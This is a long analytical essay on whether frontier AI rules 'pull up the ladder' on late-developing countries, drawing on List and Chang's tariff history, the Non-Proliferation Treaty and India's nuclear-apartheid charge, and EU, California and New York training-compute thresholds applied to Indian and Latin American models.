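# The ladder-pulling objection to frontier AI rules from late-developing countries

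## What the ladder-pulling objection says

The ladder-pulling objection is that those who are already ahead impose rules that stop others from advancing the same way. Economists first made it about tariffs. Officials and scholars, many of them in late-developing countries (countries that industrialise, or build AI, after others have established a lead), now make it about rules for frontier AI. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Governments, AI companies and campaigners have proposed limits on these models for safety. The critics respond that such limits would keep today's leading firms and states in the lead and leave everyone else as customers.

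A hypothetical case illustrates the argument. An American company trains a powerful model when it needs no licence and can buy as many chips as it can afford. It sells access to the model around the world and spends the revenue on the next one. Three years later, a group of governments agrees that such models have become dangerous and requires anyone training one to obtain a licence, pay outside testers and buy chips through an approved channel. A public laboratory in Nairobi has just raised the money to build a model like the American company's first. While it waits for its licence, the Kenyan ministries that wanted a model of their own rent the American one. The laboratory faces a barrier that the company never faced, and the company has one fewer competitor, even if nobody meant to keep Kenya out and the governments may be right about the danger. Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar,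 warned the United Nations Security Council against this sort of outcome in September 2026. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) quotes him as saying that slowing frontier AI must not become "a new form of gatekeeping".

### From tariffs to chips

The image of the ladder comes from Friedrich List, a German economist who wanted to protect his country's young factories from British competition. In *The National System of Political Economy* (1841), List accepted that free trade could benefit everyone, but only between nations at nearly the same level of industry. A nation that had fallen behind had to build up its own strength first, as he believed England had done. His chapter *The Insular Supremacy and the Continental Powers* describes England's policy as importing raw materials, exporting manufactures and keeping the colonies as a reserved market.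 List wrote that English ministers once professed these maxims openly, but from Adam Smith's time hid them behind arguments for universal free trade so that foreigners would not copy them. He compared this to someone who reaches the top and "kicks away the ladder by which he has climbed up".

List thought that only some countries should use protection to industrialise. In his *National System of Political Economy*, he recommended duties that start low and rise gradually, and warned that duties high enough to shut out foreign goods make domestic manufacturers idle. If factories failed to grow under sensible protection, he took that as a sign that the country was not ready for them. He thought tropical countries would make a "very fatal mistake" by trying to industrialise at all. He would not have applied his argument to many of the countries whose governments now use it.

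In *Kicking Away the Ladder*, the economist Ha-Joon Chang (2002) supported List's suspicion with a much longer historical record. He argued that almost all of today's rich countries used tariffs and subsidies to build their industries, Britain and the United States most aggressively. Britain protected its manufacturers from 1721 until about 1860, and more heavily than France did. The United States had the most protected economy in the world between its Civil War and the Second World War. Switzerland had no patent law until 1907, and the Netherlands had none between 1869 and 1912, so that their firms could use foreign inventions without paying. Once rich, these countries used loan conditions and world trade rules to press poorer ones to open their markets and adopt strict patent laws. Chang pointed out that income per head in developing countries grew by 3% a year from 1960 to 1980 and by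 half that over the next two decades, when the pressure was strongest. He wanted the World Trade Organization's rules rewritten to leave more room for tariffs, subsidies and looser patents.

The main historical objection is that Chang showed that tariffs preceded growth and concluded that they caused it. Douglas Irwin (2004), in a review of *Kicking Away the Ladder*, noted that the United States also began with high literacy, secure property, widely held land and a huge internal market, and may have grown in spite of its tariffs. It overtook Britain largely by raising productivity in services, which tariffs on manufactures do little to explain. Chang also looked only at countries that succeeded, which Irwin compared to studying long-lived people, finding some smokers among them, and never asking how many smokers died young. Irwin also doubted that anyone had removed the ladder. The main post-war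 trade treaty, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, has an article that lets governments protect selected industries to promote development. Many governments did so in the 1950s and 1960s but stopped because the results disappointed them.

This weakens Chang's explanation of how countries became rich more than it weakens the charge of a double standard. Whether or not protection helped them, Britain and the United States did protect their industries and later urged others not to. But Irwin's point does affect how much a country loses by following that advice. If tariffs never made anyone rich, giving them up does little harm. The same doubt applies to AI, where it is unclear whether a country needs to build frontier models to prosper or would do as well by using other people's.

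The leading countries also differ in how much force they can apply. The England that List described could only persuade. When the British minister George Canning went to Paris to recommend freer trade, his French counterpart Villèle is said to have replied that France would follow once its own factories were ready. The rich countries that Chang describes could bargain with loans and treaties, and a state that controls the supply of advanced chips can withhold the chips themselves.

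### The tools of a frontier AI regime

A frontier AI regime is any set of national or international rules for the most capable models or the means of building them. Its designers have three main tools.

Capability thresholds are levels of tested ability above which legal duties or a ban apply. For example, a developer might come under stricter rules if its model completes enough hacking tasks in a test without help.

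Safety requirements are duties such as testing before release, getting outside evaluations, reporting accidents and, in the strictest proposals, obtaining a licence. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes such measures as gates that a developer must pass before it can legally build something more capable.

A developer can test a model fully only once it exists, so a regulator who wants to know beforehand which projects to watch needs some other measure. The usual one is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. For most language models a simple estimate is close enough:

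training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the fragments of text from which it learns. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, about two to make a prediction and about four to work out how to correct it. A model with 100 billion parameters that learns from 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which duties or a ban apply. It is only a rough proxy for a capability threshold, because two models trained with the same compute can differ a good deal in what they can do.

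Compute controls limit who may buy, hold or rent advanced AI chips. They work because so few firms make and run the hardware. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) says the main chokepoints in frontier AI lie with a small number of firms in a small number of jurisdictions.

Each of these tools affects a latecomer differently. A high enough threshold exempts its smaller models. A safety requirement costs it money, and burdens small developers more than large ones if the price of the tests is fixed. A five-million-dollar evaluation adds 0.5% to the cost of a billion-dollar project, but 50% to the cost of a ten-million-dollar one. Compute controls can affect a university or hospital that needs the same chips but doesn't want to train a frontier model.

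### The argument step by step

Set out in full, the objection has five premises.

1. The firms and states that lead in frontier AI reached their position without the limits that they, or others on their behalf, now propose.
2. The ability to build such models brings wealth, security or bargaining power that a mere customer does not get.
3. The proposed limits would close that route, or make it much more expensive, for those who have not yet taken it.
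4. The leaders would keep most of what they gained on the way: their models, chips, staff and revenue.
5. It is unjust to fix an advantage in this way unless those held back have agreed to it or receive fair compensation.

Conclusion: a frontier AI regime of this kind is unjust to late-developing countries.

A defender of restrictions can accept the history in the first premise but deny that it proves anything. Perhaps the leaders faced no rules because their early models posed little danger, and the rules came when models became dangerous.

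Irwin's doubt counts against the claim that building AI matters more than using it. The World Bank has said that AI could give developing countries a century's worth of development in a decade if they close their gaps in electricity, connectivity and skills, according to a Reuters report carried by Dunya News, *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026). Those conditions don't include having a frontier model of their own. But a customer depends on a supplier who can raise the price or withdraw the product, and a country may reasonably pay something to avoid that.

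The hardest disagreement is over the last premise. A tariff on foreign cloth made cloth more expensive and some foreign weavers poorer, but defenders of frontier restrictions believe that a sufficiently capable model could gravely harm people in countries that had no part in building it. If they are right, the leaders' head start gives neither latecomers nor the leaders themselves a right to impose that risk on everyone else. It is hard to defend a rule as protecting all of humanity if those who wrote it carry on as before, so it matters a great deal whether a restriction applies to the leaders too.

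### Intention, effect and legitimacy

People who say a rule pulls up the ladder may be making any of three claims, and they often switch between them.

One claim is that incumbents, the firms or states already in the lead, intend to exclude their rivals. List made this charge against England. More recently, in September 2026, the heads of several American AI companies called for slower development, and China called the appeal a "Cold War tactic", as TechRadar reported in *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*. Establishing such a claim would take internal documents, a record of lobbying, or exemptions that make sense only as favours to those already ahead. Self-interest alone proves little. List remarked that for a country as far ahead as England, free trade served both the national and the general interest, so an English minister could recommend it sincerely and still benefit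 from it. The head of an AI company may likewise fear the technology and stand to gain from a licensing law. A law with selfish sponsors can also prevent real harm, so their intentions are a poor guide to whether the law is good.

One version of the objection is that the rules shut latecomers out, whatever anyone meant by them. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* describes a fear in much of the world of being excluded from AI by economic and regulatory barriers. The two kinds of barrier need separating. If a country has too little electricity to run a large data centre, a ban on selling it chips may change nothing this year but a great deal in ten years. Testing the objection means comparing what developers in the country built, bought or abandoned under the rule with what they would probably have done without it. Prices, cancelled chip orders and the training compute of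 local models all help with this comparison. Facts can confirm or refute this version of the objection more readily than the others, but it is also the version critics most often fail to test.

The third complaint is that rules are illegitimate if the people they bind had no part in writing them, even when the rules are sensible and do no economic damage. Jahangir and Hendrix report that Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, told the United Nations in September 2026 that AI must have rules "that every State has had the opportunity to shape". The Democratic Republic of Congo's foreign minister, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, made both this complaint and the one about effect in a speech that week, saying that developing countries should not become mere users of technology designed elsewhere, nor simply receive standards that they had not adequately helped to create. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*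 (2026), a paper on AI policy in Africa, uses the term "governance dependency" for the danger that rules made abroad will shape African AI systems without reflecting African priorities.

The evidence relevant to a complaint about legitimacy is about procedure, not chip shipments: who drafted the text, who voted, who could block it, and whether a state could stay out without penalty. The complaints about legitimacy and access also need different remedies. A place in the negotiations would answer Mottley, but it would not help the laboratory in Nairobi if the states then voted for a strict licence. Free chips would help the laboratory but would not address Mottley's complaint.

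### Universal caps, unequal rules and four questions

A universal cap sets the same limit for every party, including the leaders, while an unequal rule allows some parties what it forbids others. The best-known precedent for an unequal rule is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets five states keep their nuclear weapons and which India has denounced as nuclear apartheid. In AI, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an unequal rule under which the most advanced chips would go first, and perhaps at some point exclusively, to a US-led joint project of governments and companies. Once the project had trained its model, it could pass the used chips on to licensed bodies in participating states. The paper concedes that this might reduce the number of frontier projects in the world from about four to one.

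A rule can apply to everyone in the same words and still be unequal. Suppose the leader's largest model took 10²⁶ operations to train and the follower's took 10²⁴. A universal cap at 10²⁶ would stop the leader from using more compute per model but let the follower use a hundred times more than it does now. A freeze that bars every developer from exceeding its own largest model so far would preserve the hundredfold gap for as long as it lasted. The cap is much fairer, but the leader would still keep its customers, chips and trained staff, and the follower would still have to find the money to catch up.

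*From AGI to ASI* points out that under any patchwork of safety rules, developers can move to wherever oversight is weakest. Binding the leaders and exempting everyone else might seem simplest, but an exemption meant for a laboratory in Nairobi would also attract a company from California.

For any particular rule, we can therefore ask whom it binds, what it changed and what those it excludes receive. Whom it binds separates universal caps from unequal rules and is the best outward clue to intention, since a leader that accepts a real limit on itself is harder to accuse of bad faith. Judging what the rule changed requires a comparison with a world without it, which Irwin found missing in Chang. If the excluded receive access to models, chips, money or knowledge in return for restraint, that may amount to the fair compensation that the fifth premise leaves open, provided that the supplier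 cannot take it back at will.

The remaining question is who decided, and in AI a list of the governments that took part only partly answers it. *Architecture Without an Architect?* observes that private firms increasingly make the most consequential decisions about frontier AI. A state can therefore have a full vote on a treaty and still have no say over the model its ministries rent.

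## The Non-Proliferation Treaty and India's charge of nuclear apartheid

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) lets five states keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to every other member. It opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. India refused to sign, and its officials came to call the arrangement nuclear apartheid. Their complaint closely resembles the ladder-pulling objection to AI rules. The treaty also offered something in return to the states it barred from having these weapons, and there is now more than half a century of evidence on whether they got it.

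### What the treaty requires

Article IX of UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* divides members by defining a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had done so, China most recently, in October 1964. The treaty opened for signature eighteen months after the cutoff, so no other country could qualify by testing a device later or by good conduct.

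Under Article I, the five nuclear-weapon states promise not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help a non-nuclear state to make them. Under Article II, all other members promise not to acquire, build or seek help in building them. Article III requires the non-nuclear states, but not the five, to accept safeguards, which are inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to check that nobody diverts material from power stations to bombs. No member may export nuclear material or specialised equipment to a non-nuclear state unless safeguards cover the material.

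The non-nuclear states received two main promises in return. Article IV recognises every member's "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and commits members to share equipment, materials and knowledge where they can, with particular regard to developing areas. Article VI commits every member to negotiate in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race "at an early date" and on nuclear disarmament.

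These promises are much vaguer than the duties of states without nuclear weapons. A state that joins without them must open talks on an inspection agreement by the day it joins and bring the agreement into force within eighteen months. Article VI sets no deadlines or quantities and provides for no inspectors. The treaty is also hard to change, because Article VIII requires any amendment to win the votes of a majority of members, including all five nuclear-weapon states. Any of the five can therefore block a change to the rule that favours it. Hudson Institute's *Haves and Have Nots* describes a general ban on a weapon that accepts it in a few hands as possibly unique in world history.

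### How India came to refuse and then to test

Jaswant Singh, a senior adviser to India's prime minister, gave India's account in *Against Nuclear Apartheid* (1998). India called for an end to nuclear testing in 1954. It grew more worried about its security after China attacked across the Himalayan border in 1962 and tested a nuclear bomb in 1964. Prime Minister Lal Bahadur Shastri began to explore an underground nuclear explosion, while India sought a security guarantee from other countries but never got one. In 1965 India called for a non-discriminatory treaty, one that would restrain the states with nuclear weapons as well as those without. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty left the arsenals of the five nuclear states in place, and India decided not to sign.

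Many other governments had doubts. Albania, Cuba, Tanzania and Zambia voted against the treaty at the United Nations in 1968, and 21 states abstained, including India, Brazil, Argentina, France and thirteen African countries, according to the IAEA's record. France and China joined only in 1992, though the treaty had recognised them as nuclear-weapon states from the start.

In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device underground and said its purpose was civilian. This claim was less strange then than it sounds now, because American and Soviet engineers had tried to use nuclear blasts to dig harbours and lakes, and Article V of the NPT promises non-nuclear members a share in the benefits of such explosions. But as a historian explained in an interview with the Toynbee Prize Foundation (2024), a device for such work is technically no different from a bomb. India had made the plutonium in a research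 reactor that Canada supplied for peaceful use. India had never joined the NPT, so it had not broken the treaty.

The exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree on common conditions for selling nuclear goods. From 1992 the group required most buyers to accept inspections at all their nuclear sites, which India could not do while it kept a weapons option. The suppliers were applying one of the treaty's main duties to India, which had declined to join it. The exporters made these rules without giving their customers a vote.

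Singh described two events as decisive. In 1995 the members of the NPT, which had a term of 25 years, extended it indefinitely, so India could no longer hope that the nuclear powers would have to offer something to renew it. In 1996 negotiators completed a treaty banning all nuclear tests that could take effect only if India and 43 other states joined. Singh regarded this requirement as coercion. India carried out three nuclear tests on 11 May 1998 and two more on 13 May. Pakistan tested its own weapons on 28 and 30 May.

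### Singh's argument

Singh argued that all states have an equal claim to security. The nuclear powers kept their weapons because they believed the weapons deterred attack. If deterrence worked for them, he saw no reason why it should not work for India, which he described as sandwiched between two nuclear-armed states. He concluded that either all states should disarm or all should have equal protection. He said that India would have preferred disarmament, but that the treaty's 1995 extension had made the existing arsenals permanently legitimate.

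Singh's use of the word "apartheid" depended on counting the allies of nuclear powers as well as the powers themselves. He wrote that states from Vancouver to Vladivostok, and in Japan, South Korea and Australasia, either had nuclear weapons or were protected by a partner's, and that only Africa and southern Asia remained outside. This charge is harder to dismiss than the cruder one made by K. Subrahmanyam, a leading Indian strategist, who complained of an apartheid regime for the world's "nonwhite nations". China is one of the five recognised nuclear powers and Germany and Canada are not, which doesn't fit a racial division based on who owns the weapons. In Singh's version, Germany and Canada are on the privileged side because the United States protects them.

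In *Just and Unjust Proliferation* (2020), the political scientist Gary Bass called this kind of reasoning the argument from consistency and thought it weak. One person's lie does not give others a right to lie. Applied strictly, the argument sets no limit on the spread of nuclear weapons. Soon after its first test, Mao Zedong's China proposed to help Indonesia get them too. The argument also assumes that a country is better off with a bomb. Bass imagined that the United States and the Soviet Union had kept nuclear weapons from other countries for openly racist reasons, then destroyed each other in 1962. The survivors would have good cause for resentment but would mostly be glad to have escaped the same fate.

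He also compared the restrictions on nuclear weapons to laws that let only licensed doctors prescribe morphine. I find this comparison less damaging to India than he intended.

Countries cannot earn nuclear status under Article IX the way people can become doctors by completing the training. Bass accepted that people may fairly complain about an arbitrary restriction, and he thought today's distribution of nuclear weapons was largely arbitrary. He also argued that the old nuclear states have an obligation to move towards disarmament, which follows from the case against new ones. He thought India was right that the rule was unequal, but that this did not entitle it to a bomb.

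Singh made a separate appeal to self-defence, which Bass counted among the more convincing reasons for wanting nuclear weapons. It is unclear whether self-defence explains the 1998 tests. Singh pointed to China's help for Pakistan's nuclear and missile programmes. A critic in Himal Southasian, a regional magazine, replied that India was safer in 1998 than ten years earlier because its relations with China, Bangladesh and Sri Lanka had improved. George Perkovich, whose study Bass cited, traced the Indian bomb mainly to domestic motives, including the wish to repudiate colonialism and show what Indian scientists could do. Arms Control Today's *Indian Ambitions and the Limits of American Influence* found both a consensus among leaders that India needed the weapons for its security and a strong public desire for recognition.

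If Singh was right about China, his evidence also supports a different complaint from the one in his title. A nuclear-weapon state that helps another country build a bomb breaks Article I. The remedy would be to enforce the treaty against powerful states, which is different from letting more countries have nuclear weapons.

The political scientist Shampa Biswas agrees with much of India's criticism of the nuclear order but doesn't think poorer countries should respond by acquiring nuclear weapons. In an interview with Jadaliyya about her book *Nuclear Desire* (2014), which examines India's use of the apartheid argument, she described the order as deeply hierarchical. She noted that governments treat Iran as a rogue but rarely use the word for Israel, which never signed the NPT and has long had nuclear weapons. Yet Biswas wants to abolish the weapons and thinks they do little for most people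 in the poorer countries that acquire them. In 2013, India ranked 136th and Pakistan 146th on the United Nations' Human Development Index. Uranium miners and people living near test sites bear much of the harm. On this account, the oppressed population that the word "apartheid" brings to mind gains almost nothing when its government acquires nuclear weapons.

### The exemption of 2008

Ten years after the tests, India had obtained much of what the treaty offers its members, without joining it. It concluded a nuclear deal with the United States, which had refused nuclear trade with it for three decades. In September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India alone from the rule that buyers accept inspections at all their nuclear sites. India agreed to separate its civilian reactors from its military sites, open the civilian ones to the IAEA and continue its voluntary halt to testing.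 South Asian Voices noted some years later that India had stayed outside the NPT and the test ban and kept producing material for weapons, while the waiver had opened the way to deals with Australia, Canada, France and Russia.

Supporters justified the exemption by pointing to India's conduct. Bass quoted the Indian scholar Pratap Bhanu Mehta, who argued that India was a responsible nuclear power because it was a democracy and did not spread the technology. A test of conduct is fairer in principle than a cut-off date because a country can do something to pass it. But the suppliers made an exception for one large country that the United States wanted as a partner, and did not publish a standard that others were invited to meet.

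The exemption made the rule less unequal for India but no fairer in general. Pakistan then took up India's old complaint. Rizvi (2021), in *NSG bid*, accused the group of treating the Indian and Pakistani membership applications differently and called for an end to its "nuclear apartheid approach". Countries such as Brazil and Egypt also had a grievance, because they had given up the right to nuclear weapons and accepted inspections in exchange for access to peaceful technology, and India now had both the access and the weapons.

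### Whether the members kept the bargain

The treaty's defenders usually begin with the number of nuclear-armed states. In March 1963 President Kennedy feared that fifteen, twenty or twenty-five countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine countries have them today. India, Israel and Pakistan never signed the NPT, and North Korea has announced its withdrawal. Bass listed several members that broke its rules with secret programmes, including Iraq, Romania, South Korea and Syria, but none of those four has nuclear weapons.

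Kennedy's fear is an unreliable guide to what would have happened without the treaty. American protection, the cost of a weapons programme and revulsion at nuclear war also held countries back, and some governments that could have built a bomb might never have wanted one. This makes the treaty's effect hard to isolate, the same difficulty Irwin found in Chang's history of tariffs. Still, inspections and export rules very likely made some difference.

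The Carnegie Endowment (2005) described the premise of the whole system as the belief that more nuclear states mean a greater risk that somebody uses the weapons. Simple arithmetic shows why the risk could grow faster than the number of states. Among *n* nuclear-armed states there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs that could come into conflict:

- 5 states make 10 pairs
- 9 states make 36 pairs
- 25 states make 300 pairs

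Most of these pairs have no quarrel, so the figures do not measure the danger directly. But a non-nuclear state often has more to fear from a neighbour's bomb than from a distant one. It may be willing to forgo its own bomb if inspectors can assure it that the neighbour has done the same. That assurance does not depend on the five great powers disarming.

South Asia offers some support for this defence. India began to consider a bomb after China tested one. In 1965 Zulfiqar Ali Bhutto, later Pakistan's leader, said that if India got the bomb Pakistan would too, even if its people had to eat grass. When India tested openly in 1998, Pakistan followed within three weeks. Singh argued that Pakistan already had the capability, so the Indian tests may only have exposed a danger that already existed. Even so, equal treatment left each country facing a nuclear-armed rival.

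The record on peaceful technology is harder to judge, because Article IV promises no particular amount of it. The current dispute is over uranium enrichment, which can produce fuel for reactors or, if taken further, material for bombs. A commentary published on Energy Central reported that the American delegate Christopher Yeaw told the 2026 conference on the treaty that there is no "inalienable right" to enrich. The commentary agreed, arguing that fuel-making had brought Iran, Iraq and North Korea to or past the threshold of making weapons. The worry is reasonable, but under this reading a non-nuclear state could run reactors but would have to buy the fuel from others, which resembles the ladder-pulling Friedrich List described.

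Some Pakistani writers already see peaceful nuclear co-operation this way. Zeeshan Ahmad (2026) wrote in *From Atoms for Peace to AI for Allies* that under President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme, the United States leased its expertise and kept the right to evict the tenant. Pakistan has never joined the NPT, so it has no claim under Article IV, but treaty members also depend on a few suppliers.

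The treaty's record is weakest on disarmament. The world's stock of nuclear warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000, mostly through reductions by Washington and Moscow. But all five nuclear powers the treaty recognises still have arsenals, and New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, has expired.

In May 2026 the treaty's members failed to agree on a final document at their regular review conference, for the third time in a row. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reported that the immediate obstacle was a sentence declaring that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on the sentence, but Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear sites. The five recognised nuclear powers disagreed about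 much else but worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the text.

The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists what disappeared between the first draft and the last, including a pledge on no first use, calls for a successor to New START, and the principle that indefinite extension of the treaty does not imply indefinite possession of the weapons. Singh had warned in 1998 that the extension would mean indefinite possession. The treaty still binds its 191 members, but Izumi Nakamitsu, the United Nations' disarmament chief, told the nuclear powers that they were wrong to expect others to keep their side of it without disarmament. Kimball (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, judged that stated support for the treaty was still strong but follow-through was weak.

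Conservative critics of arms control argue that governments seek nuclear weapons for security and use the NPT's unfairness as an excuse. That may be true of the few states that build them, but the treaty also needs the co-operation of the many that don't. Herrera, Kulkarni and Garrido (2023) described a crisis of legitimacy in the eyes of the Global South (the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific). In 2017, 122 states endorsed a treaty that, unlike the NPT, applies the same rule to everyone by banning nuclear weapons altogether. No nuclear-armed state supported it.

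### How far the comparison with AI holds

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, some of which propose an AI version of the NPT. Hatz found that the comparison could be useful even where the technologies differ, because it helps to know when a nuclear policy would not work for AI. The differences also affect how far India's complaint applies to AI.

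Article IX could sort countries by whether they had caused a nuclear explosion before a given date, because an explosion is a distinct event, although India's "peaceful" explosion showed that even this line was not entirely clear. AI models improve by degrees, and the developer in the lead on one date may be behind a year later. The compute needed to reach a given level of ability also falls. For example, if better methods halved the training compute required each year, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁵ after about 3.3 years. A capability threshold that at first affected only the largest companies would soon affect laboratories with a tenth of their compute, so latecomers who accepted the rule because it exempted them could lose their exemption.

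Nuclear weapons are also a narrow class of technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy. A country can give up the bomb and still have electricity and hospitals. Bass could say that nuclear weapons lift nobody out of poverty, but a defender of AI restrictions cannot say that of AI as easily. The second premise of the ladder-pulling objection, that building the technology brings benefits that buying it does not, is therefore more plausible for AI, though still unproven. An Article IV for AI would also be harder to write. The NPT's distinction between reactors and bombs is already difficult to apply to enrichment, and the same AI model may help a hospital find a drug and help a criminal break into the hospital's computers.

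The best parallel is between chips and fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that can sustain a nuclear explosion. Both are physical, and few suppliers can make the most advanced chips. Some of the researchers whom Hatz reviewed think that inspectors could verify an AI agreement by focusing on this hardware. But chips give off no radiation, so hidden ones are harder to find. The larger difference is that anyone who obtains a trained model's parameters can copy them, which is impossible with a warhead. A country without enough chips to train a frontier model may still run one that somebody else has released, so chip controls exclude latecomers less completely than nuclear controls do. Closing this gap would require restricting the release of models as well, which would take away the cheapest route for poorer countries.

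The NPT binds governments, and the five that promised to negotiate disarmament own the arsenals, but private companies build most frontier AI models. A government that promised other countries to restrain these companies would need domestic laws to keep its word, and might face resistance from firms with a great deal to lose. A company could also change its prices for an excluded country, or withdraw its model, without any government breaking a treaty.

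Governments also disagree about which AI risks are serious, whereas Hiroshima had shown that an atomic bomb could destroy a city. Hatz cites work by Boudreaux and colleagues on the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put nuclear technology under international control. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the NPT became possible only when the two superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop nuclear weapons from spreading further. They doubt that the leading AI powers have reached a similar understanding.

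If the leading AI powers did agree on a treaty, the terms that mattered most to other countries would be easy to leave vague, as Article VI of the NPT was. Late-developing countries would have to insist on deadlines and inspections for the leaders before signing, because under an amendment rule like the NPT's Article VIII, any one of the leaders could block them afterwards.

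## Training-compute thresholds and the models built in developing countries

The European Union and California impose duties on the developer of any model trained with more than a set amount of compute, wherever the developer is, and New York will do the same from January 2027. Unlike the NPT, these laws do not set different rules for different countries, and anyone may still train a model of any size. If they pull up a ladder, they do it through the cost of complying, and only for developers whose models exceed the thresholds.

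### What the laws require

The EU's AI Act has two training-compute thresholds. The lower one, set out in guidelines that the European Commission issued in July 2025, identifies general-purpose models. It covers a model that took more than 10²³ operations to train and can produce text, or turn text into images or video. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* describes this as roughly the compute needed to train a model with one billion parameters on a large dataset. The developer has to document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers who release a model under a free and open licence can skip most of the documentation.

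The upper line is 10²⁵ operations, counting fine-tuning and the production of synthetic training data as well as the main training run. Above it, regulators presume that a model is as capable as the most advanced ones and poses what the Act calls systemic risk. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in a George Washington University law journal, lists the extra duties: evaluating the model, assessing and reducing its risks, reporting serious incidents and keeping it secure. An open licence no longer exempts a model at this level. The Commission can also put a model below the line in this class if it finds equivalent capabilities or impact.

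*Article 51* of the Act sets the upper threshold. The lower one is the European Commission's interpretation and, according to its *General FAQ*, is not binding.

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through a package called the Digital Omnibus. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reported that the package postponed many duties for high-risk AI systems, banned some further uses and widened the enforcement role of the EU's AI Office. The political agreement behind the package did not change the core duties on general-purpose models, as Record of Record's *EU AI Act omnibus agreement* noted, and penalties for their developers were due to begin on 2 August. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that the Commission had made a review of the compute threshold one of its priorities for the year. By April it had not committed to a new figure,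 according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026).

The American thresholds are ten times higher. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act both apply to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Developers of these models must publish a report on each new model's intended uses and restrictions before deploying it. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains.

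New York rewrote its RAISE Act to match California's law before the act took effect. The state had defined large developers by their compute and now defines them by revenue. It also cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*). The act applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). It does not apply to companies that only use, host or build applications on someone else's model (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026).

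Whether Europe's law applies likewise depends on where a developer offers its model. An Indian company that served only Indian customers would have no obligations under it. But if the company posts the model's parameters on a public site where Europeans can download them, it has probably placed the model on the European market. A developer from outside the EU must then appoint a representative inside it, unless the model is open and below the upper compute threshold. European developers don't have to appoint one.

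### The arithmetic for models from India and Latin America

The usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token shows how big a model has to be to reach the upper European line. With 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens:

6 × (100 × 10⁹) × (17 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.02 × 10²⁵

Trained on the same number of tokens, a model with one billion parameters would just pass the lower European threshold, and one with a trillion would just pass the American threshold.

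Sarvam AI, a company in Bengaluru, trained Sarvam 105B entirely in India, using chips provided under the government's AI programme. Sarvam AI's *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B* gives the amount of training data as 12 trillion tokens. The model is a mixture of experts, which means that it sends each token through only a few of its parts. It has 105 billion parameters, but only 10.3 billion of them are active for any one token, according to Sarvam AI's *sarvam-105b-fp8*. The active parameters are the ones that belong in the formula:

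6 × (10.3 × 10⁹) × (12 × 10¹²) ≈ 7.4 × 10²³

Putting in all 105 billion would give 7.6 × 10²⁴, and the model would look ten times closer to the line than it is.

Latam-GPT is a model for Latin America and the Caribbean, built by more than sixty institutions and co-ordinated by CENIA, a Chilean AI research centre. In *Latam GPT*, Florez (2026), the model's head of pre-training, gives its training budget as 70 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, which comes to 1.26 × 10²³ operations. The team started with Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download and run) from the American company Meta, and trained it further on regional texts. Meta had already trained that model on about 15 trillion tokens, or 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, fifty times what the Latin American team added.

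*The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (2025) looked at what Brazil or Mexico would need to train a model that was below the frontier but could serve schools, courts and public offices. It assumed 3 × 10²⁴ operations of training compute, about what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model.

| Model | Training compute | Multiple of 10²³ | Growth needed to reach 10²⁵ | Growth needed to reach 10²⁶ |
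|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latam-GPT (added training only) | 1.3 × 10²³ | 1.3 | 79 times | 790 times |
| Sarvam 30B | 2.3 × 10²³ | 2.3 | 43 times | 430 times |
| Sarvam 105B | 7.4 × 10²³ | 7.4 | 13 times | 135 times |
| Hypothetical Brazilian or Mexican model | 3 × 10²⁴ | 30 | 3.3 times | 33 times |

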